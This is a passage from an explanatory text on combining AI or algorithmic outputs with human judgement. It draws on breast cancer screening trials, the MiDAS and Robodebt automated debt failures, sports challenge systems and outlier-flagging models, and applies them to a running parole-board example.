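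Researchers can replace one of the human readers with an AI system, or add the AI as an extra reader, and measure how the results change. The AI's output then works as a vote rather than as advice, because the first human readers usually give their opinions without seeing it. Researchers can also learn the correct answer more often than they can in parole cases, because a biopsy can show whether a recalled woman has cancer, and a tumour that the programme missed is often found within a few years.

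Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the programme recalls, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it does not recall. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next appointment, typically because the woman has symptoms. Suppose a programme screens 10,000 women, of whom 100 have cancer, with a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 96 percent. It recalls 80 women with cancer and 396 without. If specificity fell by one percentage point, the programme would recall another 99 women without cancer, which is more than the number of cancers it finds.

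Human readers do not always vote independently. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, studied five UK screening services, and in four of them the second reader could see the first reader's opinion. An AI second reader would be more independent than a person who has already seen that opinion.

### An AI in the second reader's seat

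In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) used the records of 50,000 women from two London centres to compare the two people who had originally read each mammogram with a panel in which an AI system made by Google replaced the second reader. After exclusions, mostly of mammograms that the AI could not process, 45,602 women remained.

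People settled the disagreements for both panels, and the AI had no vote at this stage. Twenty-two readers worked in pairs to arbitrate 8,732 cases afresh, and they could see the earlier opinions.

The next table counts every cancer diagnosed within 39 months of the mammogram, including interval cancers and those found at the next appointment three years later. The original readers had missed these later cancers, so the overall sensitivities look low. Under "Before arbitration", a woman counts as recalled if either reader flagged her.

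| Measure | Two human readers | One human reader and the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity before arbitration | 55.7% | 65.4% |
| Sensitivity after arbitration | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Specificity before arbitration | 91.3% | 88.2% |
| Specificity after arbitration | 96.5% | 96.8% |
| Interval cancers flagged before arbitration | 15.4% | 32.4% |
| Interval cancers recalled after arbitration | 5.9% | 8.8% |
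| Next-round cancers flagged before arbitration | 12.8% | 34.0% |
| Next-round cancers recalled after arbitration | 5.5% | 8.1% |

The panel with the AI flagged more than twice as many of the cancers that would otherwise have surfaced later as the panel without it. The arbiters then dismissed most of those flags, and the two panels ended up almost equally accurate. The study was designed to show that the AI panel was no more than five percentage points worse on either measure, and it did. It did not find that using the AI led to earlier diagnosis.

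In all, the arbiters overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or would soon be diagnosed with it, and on 2,307 who did not. About 96 percent of these overrides were correct, but missing a cancer does more harm than recalling a healthy woman. The arbiters avoided about 25 needless recalls for each cancer they dismissed, so their overrides did more good than harm only if a missed cancer is less than 25 times as bad as a needless recall, and many people would say it is worse than that.

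The loss may be smaller than the figure of 93 suggests. Warren and colleagues knew where the tumour was in 84 of these women, and the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of them. Recalling those 36 women would have been right partly by luck, and the follow-up tests might have focused on healthy tissue. The AI had marked the tumour correctly in another 44, but in 20 of these it had also marked something harmless.

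The arbiters also had private information, because they could see a woman's earlier mammograms and the AI could not. If a suspicious patch looked the same three years earlier, a reader has some reason to dismiss it. Three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier images, compared with about half of all cases that went to arbitration with the AI on the panel. The earlier images may therefore have misled the arbiters in some of these cases, even if they helped the arbiters dismiss false alarms in many others.

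They may also have discounted some flags because a machine had raised them. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, in which four radiologists reviewed first readings of 220 women's mammograms. The researchers randomly varied whether the first reading came from an AI or a person, and whether the radiologists knew which it was. After accounting for whether the first reading was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the first reader was the AI. Telling the radiologists who the first reader was raised the share of errors they corrected from 13.6 to 19.1 percent.

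The radiologists checked the AI's work more critically than a colleague's, which is the opposite of automation bias. But they also dismissed 13 correct AI findings. Overall accuracy was lower when the AI read first (80.8 against 85.0 percent), because it raised more false alarms than the human first readers and the radiologists caught only some of them. The experiment was small, and 85 of the 220 women had cancer, a far higher share than in ordinary screening.

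### Fewer readings, more arbitration

An AI second reader halves the number of human readings at the first stage, but it creates more disagreements. At one London centre, which arbitrated only disagreements, arbitrations rose from 891 to 2,158. The other centre arbitrated every case that either reader wanted to recall, so it already had many arbitrations, and the number rose only from 2,558 to 3,125.

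Kelly and colleagues estimated the effect across 115,973 women from all five services. First-stage readings fell by 46 percent and arbitrations rose by 60 percent. If an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading, total reading time falls by 32 percent. Using the same assumption, Warren and colleagues report larger savings of 36 and 44 percent for their two centres, but their published counts give about 33 and 34 percent. Around a third is the safer figure. The saving will be worth less at centres where only senior staff may arbitrate.

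Kelly and colleagues also calculated that an AI second reader would raise cancer detection by 18 to 20 percent, before any arbitration. With real arbiters in the London study, detection rose from 7.6 to 7.8 per 1,000 women, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Simulations that reuse old opinions can miss such a loss. In *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) settled disagreements between the first reader and the AI with the historical arbitration decision, or with the second reader's opinion if there had been no arbitration. Neither the arbiters nor the second readers had seen the AI's output, so the simulation couldn't test how an arbiter would respond to it.

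It also matters which reader the AI replaces. Elhakim and colleagues (2024) used Danish data to simulate replacing the first reader and replacing the second in *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*. The second readers were more experienced and more accurate than the first, so the researchers expected the programme to find fewer cancers if the AI replaced the second reader.

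### An AI as an extra reader

A programme can instead keep both human readers and add the AI's vote. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on the GEMINI study in north-east Scotland, which came close to using a sealed vote. Two people read each mammogram and a third settled any disagreement, all without seeing the AI's output. The researchers revealed that output only if the AI recommended recall and the people had decided against it. Two or three senior readers then reviewed the case.

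*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske et al., 2026) tested AI as an extra reader in Germany. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa et al., 2023) did the same at a Stockholm hospital, in a trial called ScreenTrustCAD. In both studies, the first two readers worked without the AI's output, but the people in the consensus discussion could see it. All three studies took place during live screening, and the AI's extra flags led to real recalls.

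| Measure | Scotland | Germany | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women in the study | 10,889 | 15,356 | 55,581 |
| Cancers found without the AI's vote | 106 | 105 | 250 |
| Extra cases that the AI sent for review | 1,345 | 861 | 1,898 |
| Extra women recalled | 55 | 149 | 87 |
| Extra cancers found | 11 | 10 | 19 |

The AI's vote raised the number of cancers found by 8 to 10 percent. In Germany, detection rose from 0.68 to 0.75 percent of the women screened. Each study found roughly one extra cancer for every 100 cases that the AI added, although the German reviewers recalled 17 percent of the added cases, compared with 4 or 5 percent in the other two countries. The AI systems and their cut-offs also differed between the studies, so the German reviewers were not necessarily too cautious.

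Four of the 11 extra cancers in Scotland were in women whom a human arbitration panel had decided not to recall before the AI's vote prompted another review. Of the extra reviews, 63 percent took no more than 30 seconds. The most common reason for dismissing a flag, in 54 percent of dismissals, was that earlier mammograms showed no notable change.

Some extra cancers are more valuable to find than others. In the German study, the nine invasive cancers that only the AI flagged all had markers typical of slow-growing tumours. Some might never have harmed the women who had them, and detecting such cancers is known as overdiagnosis. The AI missed 13 cancers that the human readers caught, including four of a more aggressive type called triple-negative. These numbers are small, but Lehnen and colleagues take them as a reason to keep human readers.

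### Four panels compared

The Swedish and German studies recorded each reader's first opinion separately, so the researchers could work out what would have happened with fewer readers. The next table gives the numbers of cases sent to a consensus discussion, women recalled afterwards and cancers found. In the German study, the figures for one radiologist and the AI are averages over ten radiologists.

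| First-stage readers | Sweden: discussed | Sweden: recalled | Sweden: cancers | Germany: discussed | Germany: recalled | Germany: cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 | 1,403 | 689 | 105 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 | 1,848 | 704 | 110 |
| The AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 | 1,223 | 424 | 102 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 | 2,264 | 838 | 115 |

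In both countries, one radiologist and the AI found slightly more cancers than two radiologists, with about the same number of recalls and half as many first-stage readings by radiologists. In Germany the difference in cancers found was small enough to be due to chance. The AI alone found almost as many cancers as two radiologists and led to far fewer recalls. It worked alone only in the first stage, since people still discussed every case it flagged. They would not have looked at the other cases.

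Adding two radiologists to the AI found another 23 cancers in Sweden and 13 in Germany. It also led to 855 more recalls in Sweden and 414 in Germany, or more than 30 for each extra cancer. A programme short of radiologists might reasonably decide against adding them, while one that puts great weight on missed cancers might not.

The lower rows of the table are partly hypothetical because all three readers examined every mammogram, and the people in the consensus discussion knew what the others had decided. Dembrower and colleagues think this knowledge made them more likely to dismiss a case that only the AI had flagged, since two radiologists had already seen nothing wrong. If so, the trial understates what the AI could find with only one radiologist on the panel. Dembrower later reported results from a setting in which the AI had fully replaced one radiologist. According to the radiology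 news site AuntMinnie's report *AI successful in replacing radiologist in double-reading settings* (2024), the panel flagged more cases, recalled fewer women and found more cancers.

A follow-up analysis of the Swedish trial supports the idea that the discussions treated the AI's flags more strictly than the radiologists' flags. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the discussions led to recalls for 14.2 percent of the women whom only one radiologist had flagged, and 3.4 percent of those recalled had cancer. Of the women whom only the AI had flagged, 4.6 percent were recalled, and 22 percent of those had cancer. Multiplying the two rates for each group shows that women flagged only by the AI were about twice as likely to be recalled and found to have cancer as women flagged by only one radiologist, even though they were about a third as likely to be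 recalled.

None of the three studies had yet followed the women long enough to count interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, so their results show how many cancers each panel found but not how many every reader missed. MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of a different design, did follow women afterwards, and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports 12 percent fewer cancer diagnoses in the years after AI-supported screening.

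### If the AI cast the deciding vote

No published study seems to have let an AI cast the deciding vote between two human readers. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (2026), a systematic review, groups the early uses of AI in double reading into three designs, none of which gives the AI a tie-breaking vote. The AI can act as an independent second reader, sort cases before people read them, or mark suspicious areas for both readers to see.

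The Swedish follow-up analysis suggests what a tie-breaking AI vote would do. When two radiologists split and the AI favoured recall, the discussion recalled 38.6 percent of the women, and 25 percent of those recalled had cancer, or about 10 cancers per 100 splits. When the AI opposed recall, the discussion recalled 14.2 percent and found about one cancer per 200 splits. The AI's vote was therefore very informative in exactly the cases that a tie-breaker decides, and the panel formula shows that this is what matters.

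But if the AI had decided those cases, the programme would have recalled all 100 women in the first group instead of 39, although the people in the discussion had found cancer in only about 10 of them. In the second group, it would have recalled nobody and missed the one cancer in 200. The people in the discussion could also use earlier mammograms and medical history, and they already had the AI's opinion. For most programmes, discussion is therefore a better way to settle a split than the AI's vote.

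The London study allows a similar comparison for a panel of one person and an AI. If the AI decides whenever the two disagree, the result is the same as using the AI alone. Kelly and colleagues report a sensitivity of 61 percent for the AI alone at these two centres, compared with 49 percent for the panel after human arbitration. With a binding vote, the AI would have flagged about 85 more of the 723 women with cancer. It would also have caused at least 1,700 more false alarms, more than doubling their number. Some of the extra flags would have been in the wrong place.

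Simulations based on screening records from Victoria, Australia, also suggest that an AI works better as one of the first two readers than as the third. The AI was more accurate than most first and second readers, but less accurate than the average third reader on the cases that reached one. When it replaced one of the first two readers and a person still settled disagreements, sensitivity rose from 79.8 to 82.3 percent and human readings fell by 48 percent. In the simulations, third readers could defer to the AI, whether or not it was right, in up to roughly 30 percent of disagreements before the programme found fewer cancers than it does with two human readers.

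### From mammograms to parole hearings

A recall leads to more images and perhaps a biopsy, which can correct a mistaken vote, whereas Lowe and Marsh's vote settles whether Carter goes home. The closest equivalent in parole would be a model that could reopen a case but not decide it. The board would seal the model's output until Lowe and Marsh had voted. If they denied parole and the model favoured release, two senior commissioners would review the case. The Scottish study is better evidence for this design than for a tie-breaking vote. It also suggests that the model might change few decisions, since the senior readers there dismissed 96 percent of the cases the AI sent them.

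Dismissing nearly every flag is much safer when the event is rare. Most women whom the AI flagged did not have cancer, so an arbiter who rejected every flag would usually have been right. Suppose instead that the parole model sends the cases of 100 denied prisoners back to senior commissioners, and that each prisoner has an accurately estimated 22 percent risk of arrest. About 78 of them would not be arrested if released. If the commissioners dismissed 96 of the cases and could not tell which prisoners would be arrested, they would keep about 75 of those 78 in prison. Whether that was a mistake would depend on how the board weighed needless imprisonment against an arrest.

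The selective labels problem would also make it hard for the board to find out how well the design worked. Warren and colleagues could count cancers among women whom nobody recalled, but the board couldn't build a table of missed and correct decisions like the London one directly from parole records. It could still make the more limited comparison used in the Swedish trial, by counting the additional people released because of the model's vote and how many of them were later arrested.

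Even that count would rely on arrest records, which are less reliable evidence than a biopsy, and no later outcome can show whether a punishment was deserved. Cancer detection is also an imperfect measure, because a study that counts every tumour found as a success will favour a panel that finds more harmless ones. Similarly, a parole study that counted every minor arrest as a failure would favour the panel that released the fewest people.

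The information gap between people and machines is also much wider in parole than in breast cancer screening. Human readers and the AI look at the same mammogram, and the readers have little else besides older images and the woman's medical history. Screening studies therefore can't show how often commissioners would be right to overrule a model after a two-hour hearing.

One practical lesson does carry over to parole boards. A sudden rise in disagreement between commissioners and their model could warn a board of a fault years before arrest records revealed it. When Kelly and colleagues ran their AI silently at 12 London sites in 2023 and 2024, it flagged 11 to 12 percent of women for recall, while the first human readers recalled 4 to 5 percent. The researchers had set its cut-offs using data from about 2016, and the mammography machines and the readers' habits had since changed. They noticed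 the problem after about two weeks by comparing the recall rates, without waiting for any diagnoses, and adjusted the cut-offs.

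## Binding outputs, and human review kept for selected cases

In the breast screening studies, people could dismiss anything the AI flagged, and they usually did. A binding output removes that power, so the institution keeps the correct answers that people would have overruled, but also the wrong ones. Many institutions therefore make the model's output binding in only some cases and leave the others to people.

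### Simulations of full binding

A fully binding rule for bail or parole would rank people by predicted risk and release everyone below a cut-off. The best-known estimates of its effects come from simulations. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) estimated that such a rule for bail could reduce crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9 percent without increasing crime.

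Laqueur and Copus ran a similar simulation for New York's parole board. The table gives their estimates for 2015, when the board released about 20 percent of prisoners. Within three years, 33 percent of those released were arrested again and 6 percent were arrested for a violent felony.

| Simulated rule | If the model's predictions are right | If denied prisoners are twice as risky as predicted |
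|---|---|---|
| Release the same number, choosing the lowest risks | 10% arrested, 2% for violence | 17% arrested, 3% for violence |
| Release as many as possible at the same arrest rates | 80% released | 49% released |

Releasing more prisoners at the same arrest rate leads to more arrests. Of every 1,000 prisoners, the board released about 200, and about 66 of those were arrested again. If it had released 490 with the same arrest rate, about 162 would have been arrested. Some of the extra arrests would have happened later anyway, since many of these prisoners would eventually have left prison. But a board that adopted the rule would have to explain more than twice as many arrests among the people it released.

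The model also accounts for less of the 80 percent figure than it seems to. Laqueur and Copus predict that if the board had released everyone between 2012 and 2015, 35 percent would have been arrested again, compared with 31 percent of the people it did release. The board's choices had so little to do with risk that the prisoners it kept would have been only slightly more likely to be arrested than those it released. Releasing more people by almost any method would therefore have looked good in the simulation.

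Laqueur and Copus suspect that New York's parole board was punishing serious crimes or protecting itself from criticism. Only about 1 percent of people paroled after a conviction for second-degree murder were later arrested for violence, compared with almost 12 percent of those convicted of third-degree burglary. State law lets the board consider more than risk, so a binding risk rule would change the purpose of parole as well as correct the board's forecasts.

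Because of the selective labels problem, both simulations rely on estimated outcomes for people whom officials kept locked up. Laqueur and Copus checked for unrecorded warning signs by following prisoners who had a second hearing after a denial. If commissioners had denied them because of such signs, few should have won release the second time. But 24 percent did, slightly more than the 20 percent predicted by a model of the board's decisions. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the hearings were usually two years apart and the prisoners may have changed. Other tests suggested that the true risk was 30 to 50 percent higher than predicted for some groups and types of arrest, so doubling the predicted risk is a reasonably cautious assumption, though no test could cover the people who never left prison.

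The simulations also assume that people would behave as before. Under a binding rule, a prisoner with a high score would have no reason to prepare for a hearing, and little reason to take a course that the model ignored. Laqueur and Copus use their model to measure the board's performance and say they don't advocate using it to guide decisions.

### MiDAS and Robodebt

Simulations are also based on the assumption that the software will work as intended. From 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud, rule on the accusations and impose penalties. The state later acknowledged that nobody had double-checked the system's conclusions, according to Bridge Michigan (2024).

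When the agency finally reviewed the cases, it reversed most of them. FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016) reported that it had overturned 93 percent of a first batch of 22,427. The full review covered 62,784 cases in which the agency had imposed a penalty and nobody had appealed. SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*, from a Michigan business association, gives the results:

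| Who made the fraud finding | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| MiDAS, followed by an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Investigators probably caught many errors, but the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the comparison can't show how many. Even with an investigator involved, nearly half of the findings were wrong, partly because the agency was working from inaccurate wage figures. Partway through its review of the cases with some staff involvement, the agency reported that it had originally averaged quarterly wages in 72 percent of those it had reversed (State of Michigan, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017).

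Suppose someone earns $1,300 a week for five weeks, loses the job and claims benefits for the other eight weeks of the quarter. The quarter's wages are $6,500, or an average of $500 a week. If the agency assumes the person earned $500 every week, it will conclude that they hid $4,000 of income while on benefits, although they reported everything correctly.

The lack of a hearing made the bad arithmetic much more harmful. According to a court order quoted in Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023), some people had to pay, or lost their tax refunds, without a chance to present evidence. In *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), the State of Michigan said it was refunding more than $20.8 million. It later agreed to a $20 million settlement, which a court approved in January 2024.

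Australia's Robodebt scheme made the same error on a larger scale between 2015 and 2019. The government divided welfare recipients' annual income from tax records evenly across the year's 26 fortnights. A person who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second appeared to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. Officials had previously treated a mismatch with the recipient's reported income as a reason to investigate. Under Robodebt, they treated the average as proof of a debt unless the recipient could disprove it, often with payslips that were years old. When the Federal Court of Australia approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it.

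Robodebt's output was formally a default rather than a final decision because recipients could contest it, but this made little difference to people who no longer had the payslips they needed to contest it.

The central error in both systems was an averaging formula, not a forecast, so neither failure shows that predictive models are inaccurate. They do show how a binding output multiplies an error, since a faulty formula repeats its mistake in every case of the same kind, unlike a commissioner who misreads one file. Checking even a small sample would have helped. Because 85 percent of MiDAS's own findings were wrong, a clerk who examined ten at random before the letters went out could have expected to find eight or nine errors.

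### Clear cases for the model, the rest for people

An institution can limit this danger by making the model's output binding only where the model is least likely to be wrong. Elías-Cabot and colleagues tested this in the breast screening programme in Córdoba, Spain, in a trial described in OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*. An AI system scored 31,301 women's scans from 1 to 10. The AI workflow cleared every scan that scored 7 or less without a human reading, and two radiologists read the others with the AI's help. For comparison, two radiologists also read every scan without AI.

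| Measure | Two radiologists without AI | AI workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Human readings | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |

The extra cancers must have been found in the scans that radiologists read with the AI's help, because the binding part of the workflow only cleared scans. The AI workflow found 54 cancers that the standard readings missed, and missed 24 that they found. Of those 24, 11 were in scans that the AI had cleared and 13 were in scans that radiologists had read with its help. So the assisted readings produced a net gain of 41 detected cancers, which automatic clearance reduced to 30. Some of the 41 may be due to chance, since any two pairs of radiologists will miss different cancers.

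Having people read the cleared scans as well would have taken 39,834 more readings, or about 3,600 for each of the 11 cancers. A programme with too few radiologists might well decide that their time would do more good elsewhere.

The recall rate rose by about 15 percent, well above the 5 percent the researchers had set as acceptable. The programme's rules may have contributed. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* explains that Córdoba recalls a woman if either reader wants to, without arbitration, so nobody could filter out the additional false alarms.

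Radiologists also read the scans the AI cleared, so no woman in the trial depended on the AI alone, and the researchers could count the 11 missed cancers. A programme that adopted the workflow would lose this information unless radiologists still read a random sample of cleared scans. The trial also couldn't compare interval cancers between the two workflows, because every woman went through both. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the researchers called for further work on the legal and safety questions.

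*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes MASAI, the Swedish randomised trial in which the AI's score determined whether one or two radiologists read each scan. One radiologist read scans with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the AI marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or more. The radiologists also had instructions to recall the women with the highest 1 percent of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, which made recall close to a default for that small group.

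The final results cover about 53,000 women in each group. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, report that radiologists found 338 cancers with the AI and 262 without it. With the AI, they also did 44 percent fewer readings, and the rate of false alarms was almost the same. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, counted the cancers that appeared after screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 per 1,000 in the group screened without it.

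This is the 12 percent reduction that ecancer reported, but it could easily be due to chance. The data are compatible with anything from 35 percent fewer interval cancers to 18 percent more. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20 percent, and it did. Sensitivity rose from 73.8 to 80.5 percent, while specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups.

MASAI is better evidence than the Córdoba trial that a programme can safely cut human readings, because the researchers followed the women afterwards. However, the AI both assigned the readers and advised them, so the trial can't show how the assignment would have worked without the advice. The reader of a low-scoring scan also knew the score was low, and may have looked less carefully as a result.

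A software update can change which cases count as clear, and therefore who gets a second reader, even if the programme's rule stays the same. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one. The newer version did better, giving the top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1 percent.

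A parole board that wanted to bind itself to the model's output in clear cases would do better to start with releases than with denials. If it automatically released prisoners with very low scores, it would find out how all of them behaved and could correct the model, whereas automatic denials would hide the model's mistakes. The reverse is true in screening, where automatically ruling out further tests for people with low scores hides errors. Carter, whose risk is 22 percent, would probably still get a hearing.

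### Routing by confidence

A programme can also let the model decide whenever it is sufficiently sure of its answer, in either direction, and refer the other cases to people. Health Imaging describes a system of this kind for mammograms, developed by researchers at the company Vara, which refers a scan to a radiologist when the AI is too uncertain. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* gives the results from past scans:

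| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Average radiologist alone | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI when sure, radiologist otherwise | 89.8% | 94.4% |

The combination did better than the radiologist on both measures, although the AI alone did worse on both. An invented set of 1,000 cases shows how this can happen:

| Type of case | Number of cases | Model is right | People are right |
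|---|---|---|---|
| Model is sure | 600 | 92% | 78% |
| Model is unsure | 400 | 62% | 70% |

The model alone is right in 80 percent of these cases and people alone in about 75 percent. If the model decides the first 600 and people decide the other 400, 83 percent of the decisions are right.

Routing helps here only because people do better than the model when it is unsure. A case that is hard for a model is often hard for people too. If people were right in only 60 percent of the 400 cases, referring those cases to them would bring overall accuracy to 79 percent, slightly lower than with the model alone. A board therefore has to measure its commissioners' accuracy in the cases it plans to refer.

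People who review referred cases could also be shown the model's output. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history made the radiologists more accurate, but on average the AI's predictions did not. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident and reduced it when the AI was uncertain.

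The researchers found that the radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own opinion, and mistakenly treated the two as independent evidence, although both came largely from the same image.

Agarwal and colleagues then worked out who should handle each case, taking the radiologists' time into account. They concluded that it is usually best to give a case either to the AI or to a person working alone, and rarely to a person with AI assistance. When the AI's prediction is confident, adding a person takes time and may introduce errors. When it is uncertain, it is more likely to distract the person than to help.

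In MASAI, by contrast, radiologists who had the AI's help found more cancers without raising more false alarms. This may be because MASAI's system marked suspicious areas, which a radiologist can check by looking at the image again, whereas a bare probability gives them nothing to check. A parole score is more like a bare probability, so a board that refers uncertain cases to Lowe and Marsh has some reason to withhold the score from them.

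### Binding when someone objects

The people affected can also select the cases. In 2006, professional tennis tournaments began letting players challenge line calls. Hawk-Eye, a system of cameras and software, then calculated where the ball had landed, and its result replaced the umpire's call. If nobody challenged, the human call stood.

*AI Oversight and Human Mistakes* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compared umpires' calls before and after the change, including calls that nobody challenged. Umpires made fewer mistakes overall once Hawk-Eye could overrule them. They also began calling more balls in, so they made fewer wrong "out" calls but more wrong "in" calls. A wrong "out" call stops the rally, and a successful challenge shows the error to the whole stadium. The researchers estimate that umpires came to care 37 percent more about avoiding wrong "out" calls.

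The study compares two periods, so other changes in the sport could have contributed. But the shift towards the less embarrassing error is what one would expect from people trying to avoid a public correction.

If parole worked this way, prisoners would challenge denials, but nobody at the hearing would challenge releases. Carter's commissioners might then become more lenient, even in hearings that nobody challenged. Suppose a commissioner considers an arrest three times as bad as a needless denial, which gives a cut-off of 25 percent. If possible challenges made needless denials feel 37 percent worse, the cut-off would rise to 1.37 / (1.37 + 3), or about 31 percent. To avoid this, a board could also let prosecutors or victims challenge releases.

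Baseball is one of the few institutions to have tried full automation and a challenge system side by side. In 2023, Triple-A, the highest minor league, let a tracking system call every ball and strike in about half of its games. In the other half, the umpire made the calls and a batter, pitcher or catcher could appeal to the tracking system. Each team could make only a limited number of unsuccessful challenges, so players had a reason to save them for important calls they were confident the umpire had missed.

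The league dropped full automation during the 2024 season because players and fans preferred challenges. Major League Baseball then adopted the challenge system for 2026. Full automation would have produced fewer wrong calls by the tracking system's standard, so Major League Baseball accepted some errors to keep umpires in charge of most pitches. The trial is good evidence about what people will accept, but it wasn't designed to show which system a court should use.

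Challenges work well in sport partly because the player has seen the ball, can object within seconds and gets a very accurate answer. A parole model gives only a forecast. If Carter could replace the commissioners' decision with the model's by objecting, every denied prisoner would have a reason to object, and the model would in effect decide all of those cases. The people MiDAS accused knew their own earnings, but many had no real opportunity to object before they had to pay.

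### People decide first, and the model selects outliers

A board that doesn't want a model to decide cases may still want help finding its own bad decisions. Most adjudication systems rely on appeals to find them, but can examine few cases closely. Copus reports that the federal appeals courts rehear only 0.19 percent of their decisions before a larger group of judges, down from 1.5 percent in 1964. Judges on the Ninth Circuit receive around 800 requests a year for such rehearings and must work out which deserve attention.

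Copus would use a decision-predicting model to direct that attention. Copus defines a decision's "degree of error" as the percentage of all possible panels that would reverse it if they considered it carefully. If 20 percent of panels would reverse a lower court's ruling, the ruling has a degree of error of 20 percent, and an appeals decision that reverses it has a degree of error of 80 percent. If 70 percent of the board's panels would grant Carter parole, a denial has a degree of error of 70 percent and a grant has one of 30 percent.

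Copus distinguishes this from "instability", the percentage of panels that would disagree with the majority, which can't exceed 50 percent. When the panels would divide evenly, either decision has a 50 percent degree of error, and a second panel would be no more authoritative than the first. Copus suggests that courts use such cases to clarify the law. A parole board could use them to identify questions on which it needs a policy, such as how much weight to give a prisoner's youth at the time of the crime.

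To test the idea, Copus trained a model on 16,357 Ninth Circuit civil cases from 1996 to 2010 and applied it to 1,890 decisions from the next two years. Decisions with a higher estimated degree of error had more dissents, and later courts were more likely to treat them negatively. These are indirect signs of error, since a dissenting judge may be wrong. But they suggest that the model can find decisions that other judges would question.

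Such a model can be useful even if most of its flags are wrong. Suppose a board makes 10,000 decisions a year, of which 1,000 are errors, and has time to review 1,000 decisions. If it chooses cases at random, it will find about 100 errors. If it reviews the 1,000 cases the model ranks as most likely to be errors, and 40 percent of them are, it will find 400.

Reviewers make mistakes too. Assume that they correct 80 percent of the errors they see and wrongly overturn 5 percent of the sound decisions:

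| How the board chooses 1,000 cases | Errors among them | Errors corrected | Sound decisions overturned | Errors left in 10,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 100 | 80 | 45 | 965 |
| By ranking | 400 | 320 | 30 | 710 |

With better selection, reviewers correct more errors. They also overturn fewer sound decisions, because they see fewer of them. Even so, 600 of the original errors are never reviewed.

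In *Machines Finding Injustice*, Laqueur and Copus argue that using a model this way largely avoids the usual objections to algorithms in law, because the model only directs attention and a person still makes the decision and gives reasons for it. They compare it with existing ways of screening appeals. Filing fees favour people who can afford them, and a judge's quick preliminary look takes time and produces errors of its own.

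The claim is slightly too strong on bias. If a whole board is unfairly hard on prisoners from one city, the model will flag a panel's fair decision about one of them as an outlier and send it to reviewers who may share the prejudice. The unfair denials will match the board's usual decisions, so nobody will review them. A second model that predicts outcomes could help by flagging denials of low-risk prisoners even when those denials are typical of the board.

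An outlier may also reflect information from the hearing that isn't in the file, rather than carelessness. Reviewers who read only the file would probably reverse good decisions of this kind, so they also need the transcript and the panel's reasons.

If commissioners know that the board flags unusual decisions, they might also change their decisions to avoid attention, as the tennis umpires changed their calls when a machine could expose one kind of mistake. Copus proposes circulating flagged decisions to other judges, who could comment or ask for a rehearing. Unpublished flagged decisions would also go on a public "high-risk" list to discourage abuse. This might lead judges to explain unusual decisions more carefully, which would be an improvement, or to abandon them.

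If they abandon it, retraining will add to the pressure, as it does when commissioners follow a predicted vote. Suppose commissioners would grant 10 percent of one type of case on their own judgement, but fear of a flag deters half of those grants. The grant rate in the new training data will be 5 percent, so the retrained model will treat granting such a case as even more unusual.

The board can reduce the pressure by keeping flags out of performance reviews and by mixing in cases chosen at random. If it reviewed 900 cases from the ranking and 100 random ones, without telling anyone which were which, being reviewed would no longer mark a decision as an outlier. The board would find about 370 errors instead of 400, but the random cases would give it a rough estimate of its overall error rate, including errors of kinds the model doesn't flag.

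## How the law separates advice from decision

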